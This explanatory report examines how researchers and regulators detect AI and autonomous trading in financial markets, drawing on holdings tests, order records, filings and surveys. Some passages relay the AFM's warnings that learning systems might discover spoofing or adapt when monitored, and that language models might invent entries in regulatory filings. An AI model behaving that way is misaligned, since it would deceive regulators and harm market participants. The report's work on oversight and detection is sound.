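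In the August draft, Sheng and colleagues report that trades matching ChatGPT's recommendations earned 2.57% on average over the next quarter, while other trades earned 0.35%. However, they infer these recommendations from regressions fitted to each fund's own trades. If a fund regularly sold companies with optimistic scores, the regression would give those scores a negative weight and the inferred recommendation would be "sell", so the fund would appear to agree with ChatGPT. The objection therefore still stands, and the averages also include trades from as early as 2016, long before ChatGPT. Somewhat better evidence is that matching trades became more profitable after mid-2022 at companies with high GenAI Reliance.

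Goyal also asked why the method compares trades with the previous quarter's scores. For example, it compares a fund's trades between April and June with scores from calls held between January and March. Sheng and colleagues do this to make sure that the information was available before the fund traded. But a fund that reacted to a February call within an hour would have finished trading before April, when the test period begins. An autonomous system that trades on earnings calls would probably react that quickly, so the delay makes the method worst at detecting the systems that matter most to this report.

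Some funds appear to use ChatGPT in one quarter and stop in the next, which Goyal found odd. According to the August draft, flagged companies are more likely than others to be flagged in later quarters. Real adoption would produce this pattern, but a fund that didn't use ChatGPT would also be flagged repeatedly if it had a stable strategy that resembled ChatGPT's answers.

Finally, Goyal was puzzled that the test finds almost no agreement between ChatGPT's and hedge funds' judgments of companies before 2022. If both are skilled, they should have agreed even in 2017, when no fund could have used ChatGPT. He concluded that either ChatGPT or the hedge funds must have been bad at judging companies before 2022. Another possibility is that funds are skilled in ways that have little to do with earnings calls. That would explain the low false-positive rate, but not why so many funds would have started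 trading on calls as soon as a chatbot could read them.

Despite these objections, Goyal wrote that he liked the paper and believed its central result. The *Review of Financial Studies* later accepted it, according to co-author Zheng Sun's website.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT outages provide a natural experiment because a fund loses the tool while its strategy and staff stay the same. In the January 2025 draft, Sheng and colleagues counted 42 outages between the start of 2023 and March 2024, 13 of them longer than an hour. The link between reliance on ChatGPT and risk-adjusted returns was 64–80% weaker in quarters with many outages. They took this as evidence that using ChatGPT caused the higher returns.

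Only two quarters, the first and third of 2023, had more outages than the median, so anything else unusual about markets in those months could have produced the outage result. It also seems unlikely that a few hours without ChatGPT would matter so much over three months. A manager who could not analyse a call in the morning could do it in the afternoon and end the quarter with the same shares. Sheng and colleagues suggested that frequent outages might also have reduced managers' confidence in the tool.

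The August draft uses the number of outages in each quarter instead of sorting quarters into two groups. With this change, the effect is clearly significant for one of the four measures of returns, borderline for another, and absent for the two that adjust for the most risk factors. Sheng and colleagues now call the evidence weak. About 80% of funds in their survey reported no noticeable impact from outages.

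Studies with finer data make better use of this idea. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined trading volume during eight major outages, according to their university, SMU in Singapore. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), the effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during an outage, and for those owned largely by institutions that trade often. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) studied small investors during 21 full outages, comparing each five-minute interval for a stock with the same interval on the previous five trading days.

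Comparing minutes leaves much less room for other explanations than comparing quarters. But these studies use market-wide data, so they can show that some investors use ChatGPT but not which ones. Testing a single fund this way would require a timestamped record of its orders. Trading that changed whenever a particular supplier's service failed would be good evidence that the fund depended on that supplier. The test would still miss a fund that ran a model on its own computers or switched to a backup.

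### What a quarterly list of shares leaves out

Form 13F records what a manager owns on the last day of the quarter. It omits short positions, in which a fund borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If a fund used a language model only to choose which companies' shares to sell short, those trades would not appear in its filings.

WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which short sellers' trades followed AI-generated readings of sentiment years before ChatGPT existed. The researchers take this as a sign that short sellers already had AI tools, possibly as early as 2010. If so, some of the 3% of companies that Sheng and colleagues' test flagged before 2021 may have been real users of older AI. But skilled short sellers may have reached the same conclusions without AI, and the flags on hedge funds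 are ambiguous in the same way.

The form also doesn't show trades that cancel out within a quarter. Suppose a fund owns 100,000 shares of a company at the end of March, sells them all after a call in April, and buys them back in June. Its March and June filings both show 100,000 shares. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, may trade millions of shares in a day and try to end it holding very few, so their trading barely appears in 13F data. The data also leave out trades in currencies, most bonds, and shares listed only outside the US.

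Managers report holdings for the whole company, and one company may run many funds. If a language model guides one fund out of twenty, the trades of the other nineteen will probably obscure the model's pattern.

The test also looks for trades consistent with ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls. Sheng and colleagues argue that other language models would probably give similar answers, which seems reasonable for models given the same transcripts. But a model that a fund has trained on satellite images or its own trading records may behave quite differently. In the survey, about 15% of funds said they had fine-tuned or trained their own generative AI models. Sheng and colleagues are not very worried about missing such funds, because the omission only makes their estimate of adoption too low. For someone looking for hidden systems, though, a fund with a powerful model of its own may be the most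 important one to find.

Conversely, a fund may trade as ChatGPT would without using it. Its analysts may listen carefully to the calls, or it may buy research from a broker who uses a language model. To rule out simpler text analysis, Sheng and colleagues added counts of positive and negative words in the transcripts to both regressions, and their results on returns barely changed. But counting words is a poor substitute for an experienced analyst, so the check doesn't rule out funds with good human readers.

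Even a correct flag does not show whether a person approved the decisions, just as a break in a petrol station's prices does not. The survey asked how much generative AI influenced investment decisions, and just over half of users said moderately or significantly, but it did not ask about approval.

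## What can a market regulator read in order records that the public cannot?

A fund's quarterly filings show what it owned on four days of the year. A market regulator can get each order and its time, including orders that a firm cancelled before they traded. In Europe, many of these records also identify the person or computer program that chose the trade. No other outsider has such direct evidence of automation, but the records don't show whether the program was an AI system or whether a person approved its choice.

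### What European records contain

Trading in the EU produces two main kinds of record. A transaction report describes a completed trade, and the firm must send it to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. An order record describes an instruction to buy or sell, whether or not a trade followed. Firms and trading venues (exchanges and similar markets) don't have to report orders routinely, but the European Commission (2016) explains that they must keep the records for five years and hand them over on request.

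Orders that never become trades can be important evidence. In spoofing, a trader places buy orders they plan to cancel, so that others see demand and push the price up. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, warns that a self-learning program could discover this trick by trial and error. The cancelled orders would appear in order records but not in transaction reports.

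Both kinds of record have a field for the investment decision (what to buy or sell) and another for execution (where and how to trade). *RTS 22* (2016), the EU's technical standard on transaction reports, explains that execution has its own field because whoever chooses the venue or conditions of an order can also be responsible for market abuse.

The firm enters a person's national identification number if that person made the investment decision, or an algorithm identifier if a program made it. The identifier is a code of up to 50 characters that the firm makes up. The UK kept this system after leaving the EU. Under the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the code must be unique to each set of program code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for something else. The European Union (2025)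 has extended similar requirements to the records of crypto-asset firms.

### One order, from decision to record

Suppose a Dutch trading firm uses a language model to score companies based on their announcements, and trades on those scores with no human approval at any step. A chipmaker cuts its sales forecast overnight, and the model gives it a very low score. One program turns the score into a decision to sell 50,000 shares, and another splits the sale into 200 small orders and sends them to two exchanges.

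Each exchange records the orders with two codes, say DEC-014 for the decision and EXE-003 for the execution. The firm's transaction reports carry the same codes. The regulator can see that programs chose and executed the sale, and it can pull up every other trade marked DEC-014. But the code is only a label, and very different ways of deciding can produce the same kind of entry:

| How the decision to sell came about | Investment-decision field |
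|---|---|
| A trader reads the news and enters the order | The trader's identification number |
| A system prepares the order and a trader clicks to approve it | The trader's number or an algorithm's code, depending on whom the firm considers responsible |
| A fixed rule sells after any cut in a forecast | An algorithm's code |
| A model that the firm retrained last night decides to sell | An algorithm's code |
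| An AI agent researches the company and decides to sell | An algorithm's code |
| A hedge fund's AI system decides, and the fund's broker sends the order | Blank in the exchange's record |

The rule on investment decisions doesn't spell out the case of a trader who clicks, so the entry for her is uncertain. When several people share a decision, the firm chooses the person with primary responsibility using criteria it set beforehand. A firm that treats the click as the decision could name a trader who barely looked at the order, so her number in the field is weak evidence that a person exercised any judgment.

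A blank algorithm field is a more serious gap. Under the order-record rules in the FCA handbook, the field stays empty when no person or algorithm inside the exchange's member firm made the investment decision. Many hedge funds reach exchanges through brokers, so the funds that Sheng and colleagues tried to classify from their holdings may leave no algorithm identifier. A broker's transaction report has a similar gap, because the broker identifies the decision-maker only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. The regulator can still identify the client and ask how the decision was made, but a blank field gives it no reason to.

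Even when a code is present, it may not refer to the AI. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets authority, ESMA, notes that some firms use advanced AI to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no human intervention. In the example, the firm might assign DEC-014 to the selling program, which could be a short script that sells whenever a score is low. The language model that produced the score would then have no code of its own.

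The records may also fail to show changes to the system. Retraining changes what a model has learned, often without changing the surrounding program or the strategy's stated aim. Since a firm may assign a code to a strategy, it could plausibly keep DEC-014 through many rounds of retraining, even if the system traded quite differently from one day to the next.

Firms also have some freedom to decide what counts as one strategy. ESMA warns that without a common definition, a firm might treat its trading across many instruments and venues as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands. It now proposes to define a strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". A fixed rule written twenty years ago is also autonomous in this sense, so the definition doesn't help distinguish AI from older software.

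### What the regulator can ask the firm

A regulator can demand much of what the codes leave out. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, a firm that trades algorithmically must notify its home regulator and the regulator of any venue where it does so as a member. The home regulator may require a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, controls and tests, and may request more information at any time. *Article 6 Amendments to Directive 2014/65/EU* (2022) added digital-resilience duties to the article but did not change these powers.

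The notice partly solves the problem Kwon and Casper raised about AI developers, that an authority doesn't know which firm to ask. But ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception today. If nearly every trading firm sends a notice, a notice is little evidence that a firm has an autonomous AI system.

The legal definition doesn't separate systems by autonomy either. Trading is algorithmic if a program determines an order's timing, price, quantity or any other parameter except the venue. ESMA adds that an order still meets the definition if a trader approves it, so the rules treat a system that needs a trader's approval the same as one that trades alone. This is sensible for preventing faulty orders, since a tired trader may approve a bad one. But regulators can't tell from a list of firms that use algorithmic trading which ones trade without human approval.

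A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity is outside the definition, unless she then uses an algorithm to execute the trade. A recommendation to sell 50,000 shares before noon is harder to classify, because the program has suggested a quantity and a deadline but the trader may change both when she types the order.

Firms must also test their algorithms. The detailed duties are in RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted in 2016 as a *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU*. Before using an algorithm that leads to order execution, a firm must test it away from its live systems and get authorisation from someone senior management has designated. It must also set limits, such as on the number and value of orders. An algorithm that only makes investment decisions is exempt from testing if people execute its orders manually.

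RTS 6 also requires a log of every material change to trading software, showing what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A regulator might learn from this log that DEC-014 changed last night, if the firm considered the retraining material. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a large untested change.

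Each firm must review and validate its trading systems, algorithms and strategies in an annual self-assessment, which is the closest thing to an inventory. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA recommends that regulators check how firms take AI into account in this assessment. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

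A firm could try to hide an AI system by describing it vaguely in its self-assessment or leaving it out. The regulator could compare the self-assessment with the algorithm codes in the firm's transaction reports. If the code DEC-014 appeared on 40,000 trades but nowhere in the self-assessment, the regulator could ask the firm to explain the omission. The comparison would not reveal a language model that feeds the DEC-014 algorithm but has no code of its own.

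The record format is unlikely to change soon. In its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), ESMA decided against amending the standards on transaction reports and order records separately. Its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) instead recommends replacing several overlapping reporting systems with a single one. Meanwhile, ESMA wants national regulators to stop prioritising enforcement for a few optional fields, such as the one that marks short sales, but the investment-decision field is not among them.

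The law firm Linklaters says in *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* that the new reporting system could start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest. ESMA hasn't yet chosen the contents of the new reports, so it could add a field that distinguishes fixed rules from learning systems. But the main purpose of the reform is to cut firms' costs, which makes new fields hard to justify.

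### Where the audit trail runs out

The AFM report is useful because it comes from a supervisor that can already demand these records. It describes machine learning as widespread in algorithmic trading, citing the regulator's own 2023 study. It says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, and that firms' AI typically remains subject to approvals and governance that people designed. The report gives no count of autonomous systems, so its claim about autonomous trading is better read as a supervisor's impression than as an estimate of the base rate.

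The AFM warns that it may be hard to establish afterwards why a system placed an order. An adaptive model may combine market prices, news and data from several suppliers, and its behaviour can change even if its code stays the same. To reproduce yesterday's decision to sell the chipmaker's shares, an investigator would probably need the exact version of the model and all the data it had received that morning, neither of which is in the order record. If an outside supplier runs the model and doesn't keep old versions, the firm may not have them either.

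Some systems could also make suspicious patterns harder to find. The AFM's examples are programs that randomise the timing of their orders, spread them across venues, or adapt when someone is monitoring them. An investigator looking at one exchange may see only a small, innocent-looking part of the trading.

AI could also corrupt the records. Firms can use language models to help prepare regulatory filings, and a model may fill gaps in the data with plausible but false entries. A made-up decision-maker in a transaction report would be worse than a blank, because the regulator would have no obvious reason to question it.

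The AFM suggests that firms document at least model versions, retraining, changes to a model's objective, and interventions. It also proposes that every agent that can place or cancel orders have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that remains accountable for it, and that any agent created by another agent inherit its parent's regulatory status. The AFM offers these proposals for debate. With the proposed documentation, a regulator could tell whether DEC-014 changed last night, but only if it asked the firm for the records.

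The AFM doesn't measure how often investigators fail to reconstruct a decision, so the size of the problem is unclear. In many investigations, they may not need to know why a model acted. For example, a regulator can show that an order was far too large without understanding the model that sent it.

### Using order records to find learning systems

Regulators could use order records to look for AI that the identifiers don't reveal. They could, for example, search for structural breaks, as Assad and colleagues did with petrol stations. Suppose orders marked DEC-014 normally stay on the exchange for four seconds before the firm cancels them, and this falls to one second on 3 March and stays there. The regulator can ask the firm for its change log for that date. If the log is empty, the program may have learned the new behaviour by itself.

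A fixed rule could produce the same break if the market became more volatile, so the regulator should check whether similar programs at other firms changed on the same day. This would remove some but not all false positives. A learning system that changed gradually would be harder to catch, as were petrol stations that phased in their software.

With order records, a regulator could also apply the outage test to a single firm by checking whether its orders stopped or changed within minutes of each ChatGPT failure. This would work even if the investment-decision field were blank in every record. Orders from a person who uses ChatGPT to read the news might show the same pattern, so the test would still be weak evidence of autonomy.

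### The American and Indian approaches

In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator to build a central database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It follows orders in US-listed shares and options through routing, changes and cancellation or execution, and links orders from the same customer across brokers. This makes it easier to reconstruct trading that a firm has spread over many venues. But the database is organised around customers and brokers, and it does not require firms to identify the algorithm behind an investment decision, as European rules do. The US derivatives regulator proposed a rule giving it access to trading firms' source code, which would have revealed more, but later withdrew the proposal.

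AI agents are now entering US markets through ordinary customer accounts. In June 2026, seven members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the SEC about retail brokers that let customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. The brokers disclose that they don't supervise, monitor or audit these agents. The members asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as transaction logs or approval procedures. Without such safeguards, an order record that identifies the customer may not show whether the customer or her agent chose the order.

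India has tried to make the label more informative. In February 2025, its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued rules for algorithmic trading by retail investors. Exchanges must approve the algorithms, and each algorithmic order must carry an identifier from the exchange, so the firm can't make one up.

The Indian rules also distinguish between "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and replicate, and "black box" algorithms, whose logic they can't. A provider of black-box algorithms must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each one. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again. This requirement comes closer than the European identifier to recording whether a system has recently changed, although it's unclear whether routine retraining counts as a change of logic.

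The black-box label depends on secrecy rather than AI, so it covers a simple rule that a provider keeps secret and may also cover an AI agent. The rules also target algorithms offered to retail investors, so they don't require a large trading firm to disclose the logic it uses to trade for its own account.

### Reconstructing a strategy from trades

SEBI's case against the US trading firm Jane Street shows how much a regulator can learn from trades alone. In an interim order of July 2025, SEBI accused four of the firm's companies of manipulating Indian share indices. Its main example was 17 January 2024. SEBI divided the firm's trading that day in the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, into two periods.

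In the morning, the companies bought about ₹43.7 billion of the banks' shares and futures, which SEBI said pushed the index up. They also built an options position, equivalent to about ₹321 billion of shares, that would profit if the index fell. Later they sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. They lost about ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made about ₹7.3 billion on the options.

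The public could have seen the index rise and fall, but not that the same group made both sets of trades. SEBI could combine accounts belonging to different companies, match their share and options trades by time, and calculate the profit on each side. Even so, it began its examination only after press reports about a US lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of taking a valuable Indian options strategy. The records were available earlier, but apparently nobody had combined them this way.

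Jane Street said it was responding to a gap between the prices of an index and its options with basic index arbitrage, which means buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. SEBI's strongest evidence against this may be the size of the positions, because arbitrage normally involves roughly equal amounts on each side and the options position was more than seven times as large as the other side. But a firm can have a legitimate reason to hold an unbalanced position, so the disagreement is partly about purpose, which the trades don't show.

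Order records also don't show who or what planned the sequence. SEBI's reconstruction would look the same whether a trader designed it or a program learned that buying shares before selling them made the options more profitable.

In a provisional order, SEBI barred the companies from the market and impounded about ₹48.4 billion (roughly $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street deposited the money that month, and SEBI then lifted the ban. The firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025.

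## What do firms say about their AI use, and can they be believed?

SEBI's reconstruction of Jane Street's trading could not show whether a person or a program had planned it. The firm presumably knows, so another approach is to rely on what firms say in filings, surveys and interviews. Firms have reasons to understate their AI use, since they want to keep profitable methods secret and regulators may question autonomous ones. They may also exaggerate it because "AI-powered" is an appealing label in advertising.

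### What advisers put in their filings

US investment advisers describe their methods to clients in a brochure that is part of Form ADV. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) used a language model to sort more than 116,000 adviser disclosures from 2012 to 2024. According to NBER's summary, the classes range from "AI-Autonomous", where AI directly drives investment decisions, to "AI Risk Disclosure", where the adviser mentions AI only in a risk warning.

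A simple search for the word "AI" would mix these up. For example, *AI won't stay in its risk category* (Jones, 2026) reports that JP Morgan's annual report to the SEC has listed AI as a separate risk factor for the first time. This shows that the bank worries about AI, but not what it allows its own systems to do. Even the term "AI-Autonomous" doesn't show whether a person approves the decisions, because a model could choose every trade in a portfolio while a manager signs off on each one.

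Chen and colleagues also classified the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds in a commercial database. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and generating trading signals. About 2.7% of the funds in their sample met this standard in 2023. AI-driven funds managed about $12 billion in 2024, or a little over 1% of US hedge fund assets.

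That seems inconsistent with Sheng and colleagues' estimate, based on holdings, that nearly 60% of hedge fund companies used AI in 2024. The difference in years explains little of the gap, since their estimate for 2023 was already over 40%. The results differ mainly because the two studies count different things. If a fund's analysts ask ChatGPT about earnings calls and trade partly on the answers, the holdings test may flag the company. But the fund will probably still describe its strategy as looking for undervalued shares.

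The two methods also cover different trades. AI-driven funds are concentrated in macro strategies, which bet on broad economic trends, often through futures and currencies that mostly don't appear in Form 13F. The holdings test could therefore miss a fund that belongs to the 2.7%. Both figures could be roughly right. Out of 100 hedge fund companies, 60 might have staff who consult a chatbot and three might run a strategy built on AI.

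There is some evidence that the strategy descriptions are informative. Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other funds. They also beat sibling funds run by the same adviser, by about 0.35 points a month. A label that was pure marketing would be unlikely to predict returns. But after 2017 the advantage over other funds was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so returns provide little support for recent claims.

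Chen and colleagues also examined whether AI-driven funds' returns move together, which bears on the fear that many systems will sell at the same time. Their August 2025 draft reported that AI-driven funds moved together more than other funds, but their May 2026 revision reported that they moved together less. In the revision, the average correlation is 0.021 between two AI-driven funds and 0.124 between two other funds, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that returns move together perfectly.

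The 2026 comparison is between funds in the same strategy category, which might explain the reversal. Two macro funds probably resemble each other more than a macro fund resembles a stock-picker, so AI funds could look alike simply because so many are macro funds. But neither abstract explains the change, and I would be cautious about using either result as a guide to a crisis.

### Two models read the same brochures

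Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, checked 1,067 adviser brochures for statements that the adviser used AI or machine learning in investment research or decisions. A keyword search found matches in 365 brochures, and they counted the other 702 as "no" without further reading. They had a language model classify each of the 365 using the sentence containing the keyword and one sentence on either side. The final count was 163 yes, 868 no and 36 unclear, so about 15% of advisers disclosed AI use.

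Meng and Chen checked the model against reference answers for 50 of the brochures with keywords, and it got 45 right. But 40 of the reference answers came from another AI agent, all in cases where it agreed with the model, so the model could not get those wrong. A human author decided only the ten cases where the two disagreed, and the model was wrong on five of them.

They then gave the same 365 extracts and the same rule to a different model, Qwen3-235B:

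| | Qwen: yes | Qwen: no or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: yes | 97 | 71 | 168 |
| Original model: no or unclear | 47 | 150 | 197 |
| Total | 144 | 221 | 365 |

The models agreed on 247 brochures, or 67.7%. But two readers who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

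The original model labelled 46% of the extracts "yes" and Qwen labelled 39% "yes". If their labels were unrelated, both would be "yes" for about 18% of extracts and both "no" for about 33%, so the models would agree about 51% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 67.67% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.6767 − 0.5084) / (1 − 0.5084), or 0.342. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the models were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

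Meng and Chen decided before running the comparison that a kappa below 0.60 would mean their labels were not robust. Part of the disagreement was clerical, because Qwen had to support each answer with an exact quotation, and the 73 answers that failed this check counted as unclear. Ignoring the check raises kappa to 0.520, still below the threshold.

The rest probably reflects advisers' ambiguous wording. For example, if a brochure says that "our analysts may use machine-learning tools to help identify opportunities", one reader could conclude that the firm uses these tools, while another could read the sentence as a legal precaution.

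The two models marked 168 and 144 advisers yes, so they give fairly similar estimates of how common disclosure is. But they agree on only 97 of the 215 advisers that at least one of them marked yes, so reading the brochure is a more reliable way to find out whether a particular adviser discloses AI use.

The choice of labelling model also affects conclusions about markets. With the original labels, funds whose advisers disclosed AI use moved together slightly less than other funds, but the estimate was compatible with no difference. With Qwen's labels, the gap was about twice as large and statistically significant. Meng and Chen also compared what funds sold during market stress in March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025. With the original labels, funds with AI-disclosing advisers overlapped slightly more in their selling each time, though these differences could also be zero. With Qwen's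 labels, the estimate for April 2025 showed less overlap among these funds than among others. All the labels come from recent brochures, so some advisers labelled as AI users in the 2020 comparison may not have adopted AI until years later.

### How much does silence reveal?

Meng and Chen stress that an adviser without a detected disclosure may still use AI. Such an adviser might describe its method as "quantitative models", which their rule doesn't count as a disclosure. Their keyword search also missed at least one adviser that openly described using an expert system, an older kind of AI built from hand-written rules.

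They cite two other counts, which show how much the result depends on what is measured. In a 2026 study of 586 advisers, Tarun Moond found that the share mentioning AI in their brochures rose from under 1% in 2019 to about 4% in 2024. In a 2025 survey of 150 fund managers by the Alternative Investment Management Association, a hedge fund trade body, 95% reported using generative AI for some kind of work.

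| Evidence | What counts as AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund descriptions, 2023 | AI techniques generate trading signals | 2.7% of funds |
| Moond's brochures, 2024 | The adviser mentions AI | 4% of advisers |
| Meng and Chen's brochures, 2025–26 | The adviser states that it uses AI in investment research or decisions | 15% of advisers |
| Hedge fund holdings, 2024 | Trades follow ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls | About 60% of companies |
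| Trade body survey, 2025 | Staff use generative AI for any work | 95% of respondents |

The table suggests that many firms use AI without mentioning it in the documents they give clients. It doesn't show that 95% of firms use AI and only 4% admit it, because the two figures come from different groups of firms.

The less often AI users disclose, the less we can infer from an adviser's silence. Suppose 60% of advisers use AI in investment work, and the 15% who say so are all telling the truth. Then of every 100 advisers, 85 don't say they use AI, but 45 of those 85 (53%) do. Learning that an adviser's brochure doesn't mention AI would lower the probability that the adviser uses it only from 60% to 53%. If just 20% of advisers used AI, only 5 of the 85 (6%) would be users, and silence would be good evidence that an adviser doesn't use AI. Nobody knows the true share of users, so we can't tell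 which calculation is closer.

### What firms tell supervisors

Supervisors can ask firms for details that their marketing material leaves out. In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 196 firms responded and 105 completed the detailed questions on AI agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones, which can start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments.

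Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. Even if the 105 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. But the survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so the sample was not random. A firm that did not want to discuss an autonomous system could decline to take part or skip the detailed questions without lying to its regulator.

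The wording matters at least as much. In the same survey, 46% of firms had agents that act within predefined rules and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and some of these agents may also act without approval. Based on this survey, the share of firms with agents that act without approval could therefore be 2% or nearly half.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with the Bank's 2%. A gap this large almost certainly means that "autonomy" meant different things in the two surveys, though firms may also be franker with a nonprofit than with a regulator.

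The 2024 edition of the UK survey also gave a figure of 2%, but The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* describes it as 2% of AI uses, not 2% of firms. If 100 firms each reported ten uses, 20 fully autonomous uses could belong to anywhere from two to twenty firms. The matching percentages therefore don't show that the level of autonomy stayed the same for two years.

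Some firms may also give honest answers that are wrong. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms in the 2026 survey said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. DIGIT reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. If a supplier's update let an agent act without approval in more cases, a firm that wasn't monitoring it might not know about the change when a supervisor asked.

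Other countries face the same difficulties. An October 2025 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20, reviewed how authorities track AI adoption. It found that most monitoring was at an early stage and that authorities lacked common definitions and comparable data. Without a shared definition of autonomy, adding up national surveys would combine figures as different as the 2% and the 58%.

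### What practitioners say about autonomous trading

In January 2026 FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, published what its staff had heard from member firms about AI agents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists "trade execution agents" among the types that the industry is beginning to explore. These agents analyse markets, generate strategies and execute trades with "varying levels of human oversight", which could mean that a trader approves every order or only reads a report at the end of the day. Ruppert gives no numbers, so the list shows that firms are discussing such agents with their regulator, but not how many firms let an agent trade alone.

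The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, was more definite a month later. Its *AI in Trading* (2026), which draws on discussions with FMSB members, concludes that AI systems that influence prices or trades are not fully autonomous. It adds that firms are not currently understood to use generative AI directly in trading.

According to the FMSB, AI most often supplies an input to a larger conventional system. For example, a fund may want to buy a million shares near the day's average price. An AI model forecasts prices and trading volumes through the day, and ordinary code uses the forecasts to split the purchase into small orders. In other systems, AI has more influence over the order, for instance by choosing which exchange receives it.

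A program that selects exchanges for thousands of orders an hour is an autonomous system, because nobody approves each choice. The FMSB can still say that it lacks full autonomy, because people supervise the system and separate controls block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. European rules already require this kind of supervision, so the FMSB's finding is close to a statement that its members comply with the law. It doesn't show how much their AI decides between human interventions.

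The FMSB's members also have an interest in what they report about their AI use. The FMSB's paper argues that there is no clear need for separate AI regulation, which would be harder to argue if members had reported systems running unsupervised. In the same month, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants saw traditional controls coming under strain as AI agents moved into firms' core processes. That report covers much more than trading, but it is less reassuring than the FMSB's paper.

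Accounts from late 2026 mostly support the claim that people still make the trading decisions at large firms. 凤凰网, relaying a *Financial Times* report of 13 November, says that JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders know the work well, but they have a stake in the answer because the question is whether a machine will soon replace them. In *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, Lyudvig (2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production.

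According to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, some Citadel investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research. Citadel says it encourages its teams to use AI to challenge investment ideas, not to come up with them. Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff rely too heavily on AI output. If that happened, a firm could truthfully say that a person makes every decision, even if that person almost always follows the AI.

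These accounts agree, but they are not independent. They come largely from big, closely regulated firms whose executives are speaking on the record and have an incentive to sound careful. A small private firm may behave differently, and outsiders would be much less likely to hear about it.

Bracket22 shows how small such a firm can be. Its founder, Brian Kelly, closed a cryptocurrency fund with seven or eight staff in early 2025 and now works with four AI agents, according to *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. One agent tests quantitative strategies, one analyses price charts, one looks for flaws in investment ideas, and one coordinates the others. Kelly estimates that AI and computing cost him $30,000–40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million in running costs at the old fund. He says he makes the final decisions himself. He has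 not published his returns.

Bracket22 trades only Kelly's own money. A firm with no outside clients generally has no reason to file an adviser's brochure, so neither filing study is likely to include it. The public knows about the agents because Kelly chose to talk about them. If he began letting them trade without his approval, he probably wouldn't have to disclose the change publicly.

### Firms that claim AI they do not have

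Some firms exaggerate their AI use instead. On 18 March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers over false claims about AI, a practice often called "AI washing". Delphia agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

Delphia claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used AI and machine learning to turn its clients' data into investment decisions. The SEC found that it had no such capability. Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not built an algorithm to use the data, but it kept making false claims in its advertising. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", and the SEC found both claims false.

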